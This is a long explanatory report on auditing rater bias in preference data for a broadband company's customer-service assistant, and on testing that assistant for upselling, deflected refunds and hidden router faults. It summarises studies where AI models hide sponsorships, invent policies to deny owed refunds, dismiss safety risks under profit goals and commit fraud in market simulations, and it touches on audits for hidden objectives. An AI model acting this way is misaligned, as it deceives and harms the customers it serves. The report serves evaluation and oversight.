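The method's main limitation is that a principle can predict choices without being the reason for them. If upselling answers also tend to be longer, "choose the longer answer" and "choose the more expensive plan" may fit the salespeople's ratings equally well. Several lists of principles can explain the same ratings, and a short list always leaves out some of what raters considered.

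The default settings could also hide what the broadband company wants to find. The method drops any principle that applies to fewer than 10% of the pairs. If questions about plans make up 5% of the ratings, it would discard "choose the more expensive plan" however well that principle predicted those choices. The company should run the method separately on questions about plans, refunds and faults, and separately for each group of raters.

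Findeis (2026), in *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, used a later toolkit built on this method to compare groups of raters on 10,000 pairs that experts, non-experts and an AI model had all rated. The groups liked the same traits to different degrees. On the toolkit's scale, the preference for longer answers was 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert ratings, 0.37 in both sets of non-expert ratings, and 0.38 for the AI model. The sets within each group were close enough to suggest that the difference between groups was real. The traits came from a list that the researcher had tested in advance, so a company would have to add its own, such as "recommends a more expensive plan".

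#### What's In My Human Feedback

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) convert each of the two answers in a comparison into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks complex data into a few simpler parts, then learns 32 features that describe how answers tend to differ. About four of them apply to any one pair. A language model uses examples to write a readable description of each feature, and the researchers check these descriptions on 300 other pairs. A regression then measures how much each feature raises or lowers an answer's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length.

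The early steps don't use the ratings, so the company can run them before it pays any raters. They show which preferences the pairs can measure. For example, the company might find that both answers to every question about plans recommend the $50 plan, so even independent raters couldn't choose an answer that recommends the $30 one.

Across seven public datasets, the features captured an average of 67% of a reward model's advantage over chance in predicting raters' choices, with 93% for one dataset and 30% for another. In a dataset where raters had explained their choices in writing, at least one of the four active features matched the explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for features picked at random. Three outside researchers rated 47 of the most important features. By their median rating, all 47 were clear and 41 were helpful.

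Movva and colleagues also compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking each method's ten leading features per dataset. Their method produced 43 features that significantly predicted choices, while Inverse Constitutional AI produced 28 and missed that users of LMArena, a public site where people compare chatbots, tended to prefer unsafe answers. But Inverse Constitutional AI did better on one of the five datasets when the researchers tested both sets of features together. A company could reasonably use both methods, since one tends to find specific patterns and the other broad principles.

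The feature method has two serious weaknesses for customer service. Embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is correct, so the researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers from their data. The method also makes little use of the customer's question, so "We don't owe you a refund" looks the same whether or not the company owes the money. The results could therefore show that raters like refusals, but not that they like wrongful ones.

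Its findings are also easy to misread. In one dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. This was because the subject was irrelevant to the questions the raters had asked, not because they were hostile to the environment. Most described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. If the broadband company finds that raters dislike answers about the $30 plan, someone should read those pairs before accusing the sales team.

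The company can look for conflicts of interest by letting the effect of each feature vary by role. Movva and colleagues did this for raters' age, country, education, gender and politics, using a group term like $\gamma_g$. They also let the effect vary between individuals, and estimated that 18% of raters preferred paragraphs to lists, although most preferred lists. With 32 features, one or two will probably look significant by chance, so the company should correct for the number of tests and confirm any finding on new pairs.

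### Repairing the ratings

If a company suspects that a rating is wrong but can't prove it, discarding the rating is usually safer than reversing it.

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference pairs on four public datasets. The most reliable method had six public reward models score each pair and removed the pair if most of them disagreed with the rater. Models trained on the remaining pairs had the highest average quality score on all four datasets. Reversing the labels on the disputed pairs instead of removing them improved the result on one dataset and made it worse than no cleaning on the other three.

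If 60 of 100 suspect labels are wrong, reversing all of them leaves 40 wrong labels in the data, while discarding them leaves none. Yeh and Li studied only ordinary errors, and they used AI models to judge the results. Public reward models have no commission to bias their ratings, but they lack information about the broadband company's terms, so they could easily rate a warm explanation of billing cycles above a refund.

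If the company's list of conflicts shows that salespeople rated questions about plans, the company can discard those ratings without judging each one. This loses some good ratings, and it does not work if nobody else rated the topic, because no ratings would remain.

#### Giving interested staff less weight

The company can keep the staff ratings but give them less weight. In the earlier upselling example, if each staff rating counted a quarter as much as a user's, staff ratings would make up 20% of the total weight instead of half. With the penalty weight of 0.1, the trained assistant would then upsell in about 5% of answers instead of 65%.

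A lower weight reduces the bias without removing it, and it also discounts whatever staff know that customers don't. The company could instead use the regression to estimate how staff with a conflict of interest would have rated without the extra lean. That correction depends on the estimate of $\gamma_g$, which is quite uncertain even with 760 ratings per group. It also assumes the bias is the same for every salesperson and every pair.

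#### Relabelling

Reversing labels works better when the company knows which answer should have won. Movva and colleagues tried this on the LMArena ratings, where refusing a user's request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, and users had voted for the unsafe alternative. The researchers reversed up to 1,000 of the labels where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a small reward model on the edited ratings. Its accuracy on a standard safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Its performance on other skills, such as mathematics and following instructions, didn't measurably change.

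A small number of labels produced this large improvement, but the repaired reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. The researchers tested only the reward model, not an assistant trained with it. Their case was also unusually clear, because few people would defend helping with a toxic request.

An owed refund is almost as clear. If the billing records show that the company owed the customer $50 and a rater still preferred the answer that suggested waiting, the company can reverse the label with confidence. It can do the same when the rater preferred an answer that hid a fault the engineers had confirmed. It shouldn't reverse every label that favours the $50 plan, because some households need it. The feature method can find candidates for relabelling, but someone has to check each against the customer's circumstances. The company should keep the original label on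 file so that a later auditor can tell the rater's judgment from the company's correction.

#### Separate scores for policy and user benefit

If staff rate only accuracy and policy while outsiders and customers rate user benefit, the company can train a separate reward model on each set of ratings. The assistant would then learn to give the most beneficial answer among those that reach a minimum policy score. No one has published a test of this on ratings by staff with a conflict of interest.

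Different people have to supply the policy and benefit scores. In the study by Müller and colleagues, raters scored film recommenders on 18 qualities, but their scores mostly reflected one general impression. Satisfaction, trust, intention to use the system and intention to buy all rose and fell together. A salesperson who likes answer B is therefore likely to score it highly for both policy and benefit. Someone outside sales also needs to check the policy itself, since a rule that every answer must promote the $50 plan would leave raters few differences in benefit to judge.

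#### When to collect new ratings

Repairing the existing ratings can't supply judgments that nobody made, so the company needs new ratings if salespeople supplied all the ratings on a topic, if the records don't show who rated what, or if slanted instructions affected everyone. If the old pairs of answers never offered raters the choice that matters, the company also needs new answers for them to compare.

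Collecting new ratings can be better even when the old ones could be repaired. Replacing 400 pairs about plans would cost $4,800 at the earlier rates, less than half the price of the four-group comparison. A company with only a few hundred doubtful pairs can replace them without first proving that its salespeople were biased.

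## Testing the assistant for upselling, deflected complaints and hidden flaws

Fair ratings don't guarantee a fair assistant, because its behaviour also depends on the model the company started from, the instructions it runs under and the documents it can look up. The broadband company therefore has to test the finished assistant too. Its three cases (the couple choosing a plan, the wrongly charged customer and the faulty router) are good starting points.

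The company can reuse tests that researchers have published. In nearly all of them, a sentence in the model's instructions created the pressure to favour a company, and nobody had trained the models on ratings by that company's staff. The results therefore show how models behave when a business tells them what it wants. To find out how staff ratings affected its own assistant, the company has to compare copies of the assistant trained on different ratings.

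### Upselling and concealed prices

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as a flight-booking assistant. The system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, suggested prioritising flights from airlines that paid the booking site a commission, but left the model free to recommend others. The researchers chose the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, so a model's bias towards particular airlines couldn't explain the results.

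In the main experiment, a customer asked for a recommendation, and the model could offer a cheap flight or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Companies can now build on newer models, so these figures are a reason to run the test but don't predict its result.

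The flight recommendation was one of seven situations in which Wu and colleagues saw a conflict between customer and company. Most have a counterpart at the broadband company.

| Situation | Published result | Broadband version |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal products, one sponsored and more expensive | 18 of 23 models recommended the expensive one more than half the time | The couple ask which plan they need |
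| The customer asks to buy a product that isn't sponsored | Every model sometimes brought up the sponsored one, at rates from about 30% to 100% | A customer orders the $30 plan |
| The model describes both products | No false facts, but Grok 4.1 Fast made the sponsored one sound better 96% of the time | A customer asks how the plans differ |
| The customer might be wary of a sponsored product | Models that brought it up hid the sponsorship 65% of the time on average | The assistant suggests a partner's streaming package |
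| The sponsored product has a flaw | Tested only through price, which models left out 21% of the time on average | The router has a known fault |
| The model can do a job that a sponsor also sells | Every model solved the maths problem, but most also advertised a study service | A customer asks how to change a setting that an engineer would charge for |
| The sponsored service is likely to harm the customer | Nine of ten models promoted payday lenders at least 60% of the time | A customer behind on bills asks for help |

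A model can do well in one of these situations and badly in another. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never promoted the payday lenders, but when it brought up a sponsored flight, it hid the sponsorship 98% of the time. GPT-5.1 never advertised the study service but recommended the lenders in 71% of its answers. If the company averaged its results into one score for commercial bias, it would miss these differences.

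A fact check wouldn't catch most of this behaviour either. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about cost, duration or stopovers when the models described flights. The harm came from what the models recommended, praised or left out, as in the true but unhelpful answer that the couple should buy the $50 plan. The company should record separately whether the assistant recommended the larger plan, whether it mentioned that plan without being asked, whether it left out the cheaper plan or its price, and whether it stated something false.

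The customers in the test should vary in how well off they seem. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to customers with privileged occupations and 49% of the time to disadvantaged customers. If every household in the broadband test sounds short of money, the company may underestimate how often its assistant upsells to better-off customers.

An instruction to put the customer first may not be enough. When Wu and colleagues added one, many models recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time, even when told to act only in the customer's interest. The company has to rerun the test whenever it changes the instructions.

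### Errors in the test itself

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated these experiments on ten models that anyone can download and two from OpenAI. The ten recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. The two OpenAI models averaged 53%. The general finding therefore held for a mostly different set of models.

The supposedly close match between Maier and colleagues' baseline for GPT-3.5 (0.81) and the original (0.86) is less convincing, because the two numbers probably measure different things. Maier and colleagues' figure comes from their statistical model and is in log-odds, so it corresponds to a probability of 69%. The original baselines all lie between 0 and 1 and look like probabilities.

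The replication is most useful to the broadband company for its mistakes. Working from the published description, the researchers made three errors that each changed a result by tens of percentage points without causing any visible failure:

- They gave the automated judge too little room to finish reasoning. It returned nothing, the software recorded "unclear", and the rate of sponsored recommendations came out at 4.7% instead of around 65%.
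- Some models put their reply in a field meant for private reasoning. The software stored an empty reply, which the judge never saw.
- The judge read the models' private reasoning, found the word "sponsoring" there and concluded that the customer had been told. Concealment then appeared to be 3%, when the original study had found about 96%.

Two of these errors would have made a biased assistant look fair. The company can guard against them by reading a hundred replies by hand before it trusts the totals, and by checking that the judge sees exactly what the customer sees.

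The measured rate of sponsored recommendations depends on which model judges the replies, even when the judge works properly. When Maier and colleagues gave the same thousand replies to three judges, the rate was 47% with GPT-4o, 65% with gpt-oss-120b and 71% with GPT-4o mini. If the company changes judges, it can't compare the new rate with last year's until the new judge has classified last year's replies too, so it should keep them.

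The replication also tested requests that customers can add themselves. One, at most thirty tokens (word fragments) long, asked the model to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. It reduced sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% in the ten downloadable models and from 53% to zero in the two from OpenAI. The instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight probably caused much of the reduction, since that instruction alone reduced the rate to 2.4%. Asking the model to act as an independent adviser was much less effective and left the rate at 20.1%.

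So the models could find the cheaper flight all along, and they followed a customer's clear rule over a company's vague preference. That doesn't help the couple, who don't know they need to ask. The broadband company could ask for the comparison table in its own instructions, but it would have to test whether this works as well as a customer's request. Telling GPT-4o in the system prompt to serve only the customer reduced its rate from 45% to 26%, while the customer's request for a table reduced it to zero.

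### When the larger plan is the right answer

The two flights in the flight experiments had comparable schedules, so the cheaper one was better for almost anyone. The broadband company can't assume the same about its cheaper plan, because some households need the $50 plan and the assistant is right to recommend it to them.

The company should therefore decide which plan suits each test household before it runs the test. For example, it could assign the $30 plan to households whose use never exceeds 80 megabits per second and the $50 plan to households whose use regularly exceeds 120. Independent raters can assess the households in between, and the company can report those separately. If a household knows the price and says it wants the fastest connection available, it should count as suited to the $50 plan, whatever its use.

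The test then needs equal numbers of households suited to the larger plan and households suited to the smaller one. The figures below are invented and are for 100 households of each kind.

| Assistant | Recommended the $50 plan where $30 was enough | Recommended the $30 plan where it was too small | Likeliest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | Judges needs poorly but favours neither plan |
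| B | 20 | 2 | Favours the more expensive plan |
| C | 0 | 60 | Avoids upselling by rarely recommending the larger plan |

A company needs both columns to compare A, B and C. If it counted only unneeded recommendations of the $50 plan, it would treat A and B as equally biased and choose C. It would rate B as the worst if it counted every recommendation of that plan, even though B serves households with heavy use best.

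Plan names may also influence the assistant. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that models strongly preferred well-known brands when products were otherwise identical, but that the preference disappeared when the products differed in quality. Testers could call the plans "Premium" and "Basic" in half the trials and "Plan 1" and "Plan 2" in the rest. This would show whether the assistant is responding to the label or to what the household needs.

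### Deflected complaints

A test of deflection should start with cases where the company's records establish what the customer is owed. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes such a test, KnownLieBench, which has 112 cases from eight areas of customer service, including refunds, subscription cancellations and billing disputes. In 64 of them, the written policy entitles the customer to what they ask for, and in the other 48, refusing is correct.

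Before each conversation, the researchers ask the model a neutral question, such as whether the customer is entitled to a refund to the original payment method. If it answers wrongly, they don't score the case for deception, because the model may lack the information. They then give the model a business reason to favor the opposite outcome, without telling it to lie, and have it talk to a simulated customer. Some customers are trusting and others are suspicious, and the suspicious ones are more likely to look up the policy.

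Some of the 18 models rarely made false claims under this pressure, while others did so in several areas. In five of the eight areas, they most often did this by inventing a policy. KnownLieBench reads the final outcome from the simulated company's system, so a model that says it has issued a refund gets no credit unless it has.

The broadband company can reproduce this with its $50 case. It first asks the assistant whether the customer gave the required notice and what the terms provide. Then it has one simulated customer accept the advice to wait for the next statement and another insist on the refund. The deflection rate is the share of customers owed a refund whose cases end with neither the refund nor a handover to someone who can issue it. As with the planted pairs, the test also needs customers who gave notice too late to be owed the refund.

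#### When the policy is unclear

Many complaints have no single right outcome. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) uses 40 return requests built around unclear passages in Amazon's returns policy, such as what counts as "unused". Ten simulated customers made each request, and four models handled all 400 combinations. A language model scored each conversation separately on how well it served the company's interest and how many of the customer's goals it met. Two of the researchers work at Amazon, which also supported the project.

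| Model | Company's interest (out of 5) | Customer's goals (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.51 | 3.41 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.34 | 2.79 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.19 | 3.32 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 2.56 | 3.14 |

GPT-5 had the highest score for both the company and the customer, so serving the company doesn't have to mean serving the customer worse. GPT-OSS-120B came second for the company and last for the customer, which is the pattern the broadband company should look for. A single satisfaction score would make this difference harder to see.

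Small gaps between these scores mean little. When Borkakoty and colleagues had two other models judge a sample of the conversations, their rankings agreed with the main judge's less on the two interests than on anything else. The correlations were 0.42 and 0.35, compared with 0.80 and 0.71 for the quality of the dialogue. The models handling the complaints were also inconsistent. On repeat runs of the same case, GPT-4.1 reached the same outcome 69.5% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B only 28.6%. The company should run each complaint several times, because a single refusal may be due to chance.

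Outgoing and anxious customers also got slightly better results relative to the company, and agreeable ones got slightly worse results. A test in which every customer argues back could miss complaints that the assistant deflects when people politely accept its first answer.

#### Customers who give up

When a customer stops replying, a complaint can look resolved. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) record whether the simulated customer accepted the result or gave up. They built 2,500 complaints from public exchanges between customers and companies on X. The simulated customer gives only part of the story at first, so the assistant has to ask for the rest. The researchers also score how the assistant treated the customer, how it ran the process and how fair the outcome was.

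Simulated customers gave up in 1 to 5% of conversations with GPT-5 and 39 to 46% of those with Gemini 2.5 Flash, depending on the industry. Acceptance alone would have been a poor measure of quality. In all five industries, customers accepted a result from Llama 3.3 70B more often than from Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet the judge scored Llama's handling lower.

A generous offer doesn't prove that an assistant handled a complaint well either. Ng and colleagues found that models often offered goodwill payments before they understood the complaint. DeepSeek-V4-Pro handled complaints slightly better than GPT-5 while offering 15% less. The broadband company shouldn't give its assistant full marks for a $20 voucher if the customer was owed $50.

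#### Passing a problem to a person

Sometimes an assistant should pass a complaint to someone with more authority, and a commercial objective may make it less likely to do so. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026), eight models reviewed internal documents about possible safety problems at a fictional manufacturer of cleaning products. In one case, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but a safety coordinator described the total as below the reporting threshold.

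Without a stated objective, the models recommended telling the board in 74.4% of trials. When the system prompt made maximising profitability their main objective, the rate fell to 60.5%, even though it also warned them against missing serious risks. When the prompt spelled out the consequences of both kinds of mistake, the rate fell only to 66.0%.

These were internal safety reports, not customer complaints. A model might behave differently when an annoyed customer is waiting for an answer, so the 14-point fall isn't an estimate for complaints. The company can easily repeat the experiment by running the same complaints with and without the sentence about business goals and counting how many reach a person.

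Milder wording may not solve the problem. In a further experiment on four models, models given the objective of using "sound business judgment" dismissed a risk 7.2 percentage points more often on average, close to the 8.3-point increase with a profit objective. A safety objective changed the rate by only 0.6 points. The effect of the profit objective varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly reacted to it, while o4-mini's rate of dismissal rose by about 20 points.

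So's models also rated the same risk as less severe when they had a profit objective. If the broadband company sends only "high severity" complaints to a supervisor and lets the assistant rate them, the assistant may mark serious complaints as minor. Those complaints would not reach the supervisor, and the company's records would not show them as serious. A person should read a random sample of the complaints that the assistant marked as minor.

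### Faults the company knows about

Published tests of whether an assistant volunteers a known defect in its own company's product are hard to find. The closest is the vehicle-recall part of KnownLieBench, in which a customer asks for a repair the maker owes them. That customer already knows what to ask for, whereas the broadband customer knows only that the connection keeps dropping and may never learn that the router is faulty unless the assistant mentions it.

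The company can adapt the method. It first asks the assistant a neutral question about which routers have the confirmed fault. If the assistant can't answer, the engineers' notice is probably missing from the documents it searches, and neither ratings nor incentives need be to blame. If it can, three simulated customers with the faulty router then contact it:

- One asks whether the router has any known faults.
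- Another describes the dropped connections and asks what to do.
- The last asks to buy the $90 signal booster.

All three customers need to hear about the fault and the free replacement, but each gives the assistant less of a prompt than the one before. An assistant that tells only the first customer answers direct questions truthfully but hides the fault from everyone else. The order of its advice also matters, because a customer who has already bought the booster gains little from reading about the free replacement two paragraphs later.

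This test again needs matched customers, each with a working router and a weak signal. The company should also check whether the assistant invents facts to reassure them. In El and Zou's experiment, a model made up product details about a silicone watch cover.

#### Favouring the maker's own products

Another form of concealment is to present a company's own product as better than its rivals. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models for this and five other manipulative habits, using 660 prompts written to provoke them. The models favoured their own company's product in 29% of replies on average, with rates from 1% for Mistral 7B to 64% for GPT-4. All the models predate 2025, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

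*How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) tested which brands 102 models recommended in 42 categories. When recommending an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named the company's own assistant, Claude, 92% of the time, compared with 15% for other developers' models. But models didn't favour their developers' other products, and Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other models did.

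A model may favour whichever identity its instructions give it. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to match their own name and a rival's with good and bad words. GPT-4o strongly favoured its own name on OpenAI's website but showed no preference through the interface that developers use, where it apparently couldn't identify itself. The preference returned when the researchers told it that it was ChatGPT, and when they told it that it was Gemini, it favoured Gemini.

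Word matching is very different from advising a customer, but the result is a good reason to test the broadband assistant under the exact system prompt it uses with customers. An assistant that seems impartial when its instructions don't say whom it works for may behave differently when they name the company.

The questions should also match what customers ask. When asked to name a running shoe brand, the models in Parikh's study most often named Nike. When asked for a recommendation and then for the one they would pick, they most often chose Brooks. The most common brand differed between the two kinds of question in 26 of the 42 categories. Testers should therefore ask the assistant which plan the couple should buy, rather than only asking it to list the company's plans.

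### Tracing a fault to the ratings

Suppose the assistant recommends the $50 plan to 25% of households that don't need it. The cause could be the staff ratings, the instructions or the starting model. Even a model with no sales instruction may treat customers badly. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated sellers who knew more than their customers and found widespread fraud by models that had no stated objective. Instructions to care about others' interests eliminated the fraud.

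A natural first step is to compare the assistant with the model it started from. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose such a comparison for a public model before and after preference training. It shows what training changed, but not whether different raters would have led to other changes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that testing some of their predictions about raters requires models known to have had different raters.

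The company can make such models itself by training two copies of the assistant, one on staff ratings and the other on independent ratings. Both copies have the same starting model, questions, pairs of answers, number of ratings for each pair and training settings. The company then runs both on the same test, first with neutral instructions and then with its usual ones. The percentages below are invented and show the share of households that were recommended the $50 plan when they didn't need it.

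| Model | Neutral instructions | Usual instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% | 18% |
| Copy trained on independent ratings | 6% | 14% |
| Copy trained on staff ratings | 16% | 25% |

Down each column, the difference is due to the ratings. The staff copy upsells 10 percentage points more often than the independent copy with neutral instructions, and 11 points more often with the usual instructions. Across each row, the usual instructions add another 8 or 9 points. In this example, both the ratings and the instructions increase upselling, so fixing only one would leave the effect of the other.

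Comparing the staff copy only with the starting model would have understated the effect of staff ratings. With neutral instructions, upselling is just 6 points higher in the staff copy than in the starting model, but independent ratings would have lowered it by 4 points, so the staff ratings left it 10 points higher than independent ratings would have.

#### How sure the company can be

By the formula used to compare raters, detecting a gap between 16% and 6% takes about 150 independent test conversations for each copy, and detecting a gap between 8% and 6% takes about 2,550. These figures account only for chance differences between conversations. Training also involves chance, such as in the order in which a model sees the pairs, so two copies trained on identical ratings will differ a little.

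The company should therefore train several copies of the assistant on each set of ratings. Suppose it trains three on staff ratings and three on independent ratings, then ranks all six by how much they upsell. If the source of the ratings makes no difference, the staff copies are equally likely to take any of 20 sets of places in the ranking, so the chance that they take the top three is 1 in 20. With four copies of each, the chance that the staff copies take the top four is 1 in 70. Extra copies take computing time but no new ratings.

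Answer length can distort the comparison. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that models tuned on people's preferences wrote longer replies than untuned ones. If staff like long answers, their copy will have more room to mention the $50 plan. Counting only the plans each copy recommends, rather than every plan it mentions, largely avoids this problem.

As in the comparison of raters, a gap between the copies could come from staff knowledge or loyalty rather than a personal stake. A third copy trained on ratings from uninvolved staff would help tell these causes apart.

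The company should also test the assistant on subjects that the ratings never covered. Parikh compared three public models at successive stages of training and found that preference training moved their choice of brand by 11 to 24 percentage points towards the brand that models tend to recommend. Yet the training data contained almost no comparisons of brands. In one set of 260,000 pairs, the preferred answer named that brand three times. A search of the staff ratings for "$50 plan" could therefore find nothing even if the ratings had changed which plan the assistant recommends.

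KnownLieBench, the published test most similar to the two-copy test, is somewhat reassuring. It tested existing models and also trained models on rewards for honesty or for business results. Training for honesty reduced deception, and none of the business rewards increased it by more than chance could explain. But KnownLieBench measured false claims about what a customer was owed, so it wouldn't detect a model that had learned to recommend the larger plan more often without making any false claim.

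### Audits for hidden objectives

Other research looks for behaviour in a trained model that nobody thought to test. *AuditBench* (2026) evaluates techniques for doing this on models with hidden behaviours, so researchers can check whether a technique finds them.

The broadband company can use this idea to check its own tests. It trains one more copy on ratings in which the upselling answer always wins, and gives it to testers along with the ordinary copies, without saying which is which. If the testers can't pick it out, then their finding nothing wrong with the real assistant is very weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The company must keep the copy trained to upsell away from customers.

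Auditors can also look inside the models. *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces in activation differences* is both the title and the main finding of a 2025 paper by Minder and colleagues that *AuditBench* cites. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Comparing them in the staff and independent copies might help auditors find a subject worth testing. They would still need to test the copies in conversation to find out whether customers were worse off.

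Such an audit requires access to the model's internals. A company that tunes a supplier's model through an online service can usually see only the model's replies, so it would have to ask the supplier to do the audit.

### What to measure after launch

Simulated customers don't pay real bills, so the company also needs to track what happens to actual customers. It can take most of the figures from its billing and support systems rather than rely on the assistant's own account of what it did.

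| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of owed refunds that customers receive within 30 days | Deflected complaints | It misses debts that the billing records don't show |
| Repeat contacts about the same problem | Complaints closed without a solution | It falls when customers give up |
| Time between asking to cancel and the cancellation | Obstruction | Some customers change their minds for good reasons |
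| Actual use three months after buying the $50 plan | Upselling | Some households buy for a need that comes later |
| Free replacements among customers with the faulty router | Hidden defects | Some customers get one through a shop |

Which customers to count depends on what is being measured. Suppose the company overcharged 1,000 people, 400 of them contacted the assistant, and 300 got their money back. The assistant succeeded with 75% of those who asked, which is the fairer test of its performance. But only 30% of the people the company owed received a refund, and that figure shows how many customers the company could help by paying refunds without waiting for a complaint.

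Cancellations are the easiest figure to misread. A fall may mean that the assistant has started to solve the problems that made people leave, or that it makes so many offers that customers can't work out how to cancel, and the sales team would see either as good news. The company can tell the two apart by looking only at customers who clearly asked to cancel and checking how many were still paying a month later without having accepted an offer.

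To compare an old assistant with a repaired one, the company can assign customers to them at random, as Nubank does with new versions. Each group would need about 290 customers who are owed a refund to detect a rise from 70% to 80% in the share who receive it. The company shouldn't use this method to measure the harm done by a copy it already knows upsells, because the test would harm the customers assigned to that copy.

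## What law and professional standards require

No law in the United States, the UK or the European Union appears to regulate who may rate a company's assistant. If biased ratings get a company into legal trouble, it will usually be because the assistant misled a customer, which ordinary consumer law already forbids. Newer rules cover the data behind certain high-risk AI systems, and others cover the independence of people who review products or assess AI. Some of these rules come close to regulating the choice of raters, but few apply to a broadband company's customer service.

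### What the assistant tells customers

In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that passengers could travel first and claim the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused Moffatt a refund and argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded about C$650 in damages.

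The tribunal's ruling against Air Canada doesn't bind other courts, but it suggests that the technical cause of a false statement may matter very little. Air Canada lost without giving the tribunal any information about how its chatbot worked. If a broadband company's assistant falsely told a couple that video calls require the $50 plan, they could make the same kind of claim. They would have to show that the company was careless and that they relied on the statement, but they wouldn't have to show who had rated the assistant's answers.

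In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent, so a company can't defend a misleading answer from its assistant by saying that no employee wrote it.

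According to the UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for its AI agent just as it is for an employee, even when another firm designed or supplied the agent. The agent must give customers accurate answers about prices, products and rights, and all the information they need to make informed decisions. It must not make it difficult for them to use their rights. A company that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

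Under the guidance, a company should also consider what data its assistant needs, test the assistant before launch, check it regularly and fix problems quickly. The CMA warns that a business may break the law if it doesn't take appropriate steps to train its AI agent, or to check that its supplier has done so. Biased ratings could be part of such a failure. But under the guidance, the person who reviews the assistant's exchanges with customers need only be "someone with appropriate experience", which would include an experienced salesperson on commission.

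In the EU, the main law is still the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It bans misleading statements, misleading omissions and aggressive selling before, during and after a sale, and it applies to any company that targets EU consumers, wherever it is based. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act*, proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state.

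The proposal would also ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a similar ban already covers online platforms, but the new one would cover every trader with an online interface. It would also apply to "operating" an interface manipulatively, which could include running a chat assistant that steers customers towards expensive plans. For widespread infringements, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The proposal is not yet law, as Parliament and the Council still have to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

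In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes parts of the proposal but argues that it still leaves too much to users. Relying on users works badly against upselling, which they may never notice.

### Loyalty and secret instructions

Consumer law mainly concerns whether an answer misled the customer. Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, also concerns whom the agent is supposed to serve. A human employee doing the support assistant's job would be the company's agent and would owe the customer honesty but not loyalty.

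The couple's position is different when an assistant acts for them, for example by comparing every provider's plans and signing them up for one. A human agent in that role couldn't accept secret instructions from the broadband company to favour its $50 plan. Under agency law, people can consent to their agent's conflict of interest only if they know the relevant facts. The couple can't consent to an instruction kept secret from them, so an agent who follows it can breach the duty of loyalty even if the plan suits them.

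Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, find that duties of loyalty and rules on conflicts of interest are missing from the computer science of AI agents. They argue that developers should include them when training models to follow human values. They use agency law to specify harms to avoid and goals to meet, then look for technical ways to do both. They don't think courts should simply treat software as a human agent. Like Lange's moral argument for loyalty, this is a case for building assistants differently, and no regulator can enforce it against the broadband company today.

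A bias learned from ratings would be harder to disclose than a secret instruction, because the system prompt contains no sentence the company could show users, and the company may not know about the bias. It could still tell users who rated the answers and how it paid the raters.

### What the EU AI Act asks about training data

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating the ratings themselves. The current text, which the Commission publishes as European Commission's *Article 10*, applies to high-risk AI systems. Developers of those systems will have to manage several things that matter for preference pairs:

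- how they collected the data and where it came from;
- how they labelled, cleaned and combined it;
- what they assume the data measures and represents;
- whether it has gaps that prevent them from complying with the Act.

The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible.

The duty to state assumptions could be the most useful part of Article 10 for rating work. A company would have to decide whether a salesperson's choice is supposed to measure what helps the customer, what follows company policy or what sells. If it chose what helps the customer, it would have a reason to ask about the salesperson's commission. But Article 10 doesn't specify who may label the data or mention labellers' pay or conflicts of interest.

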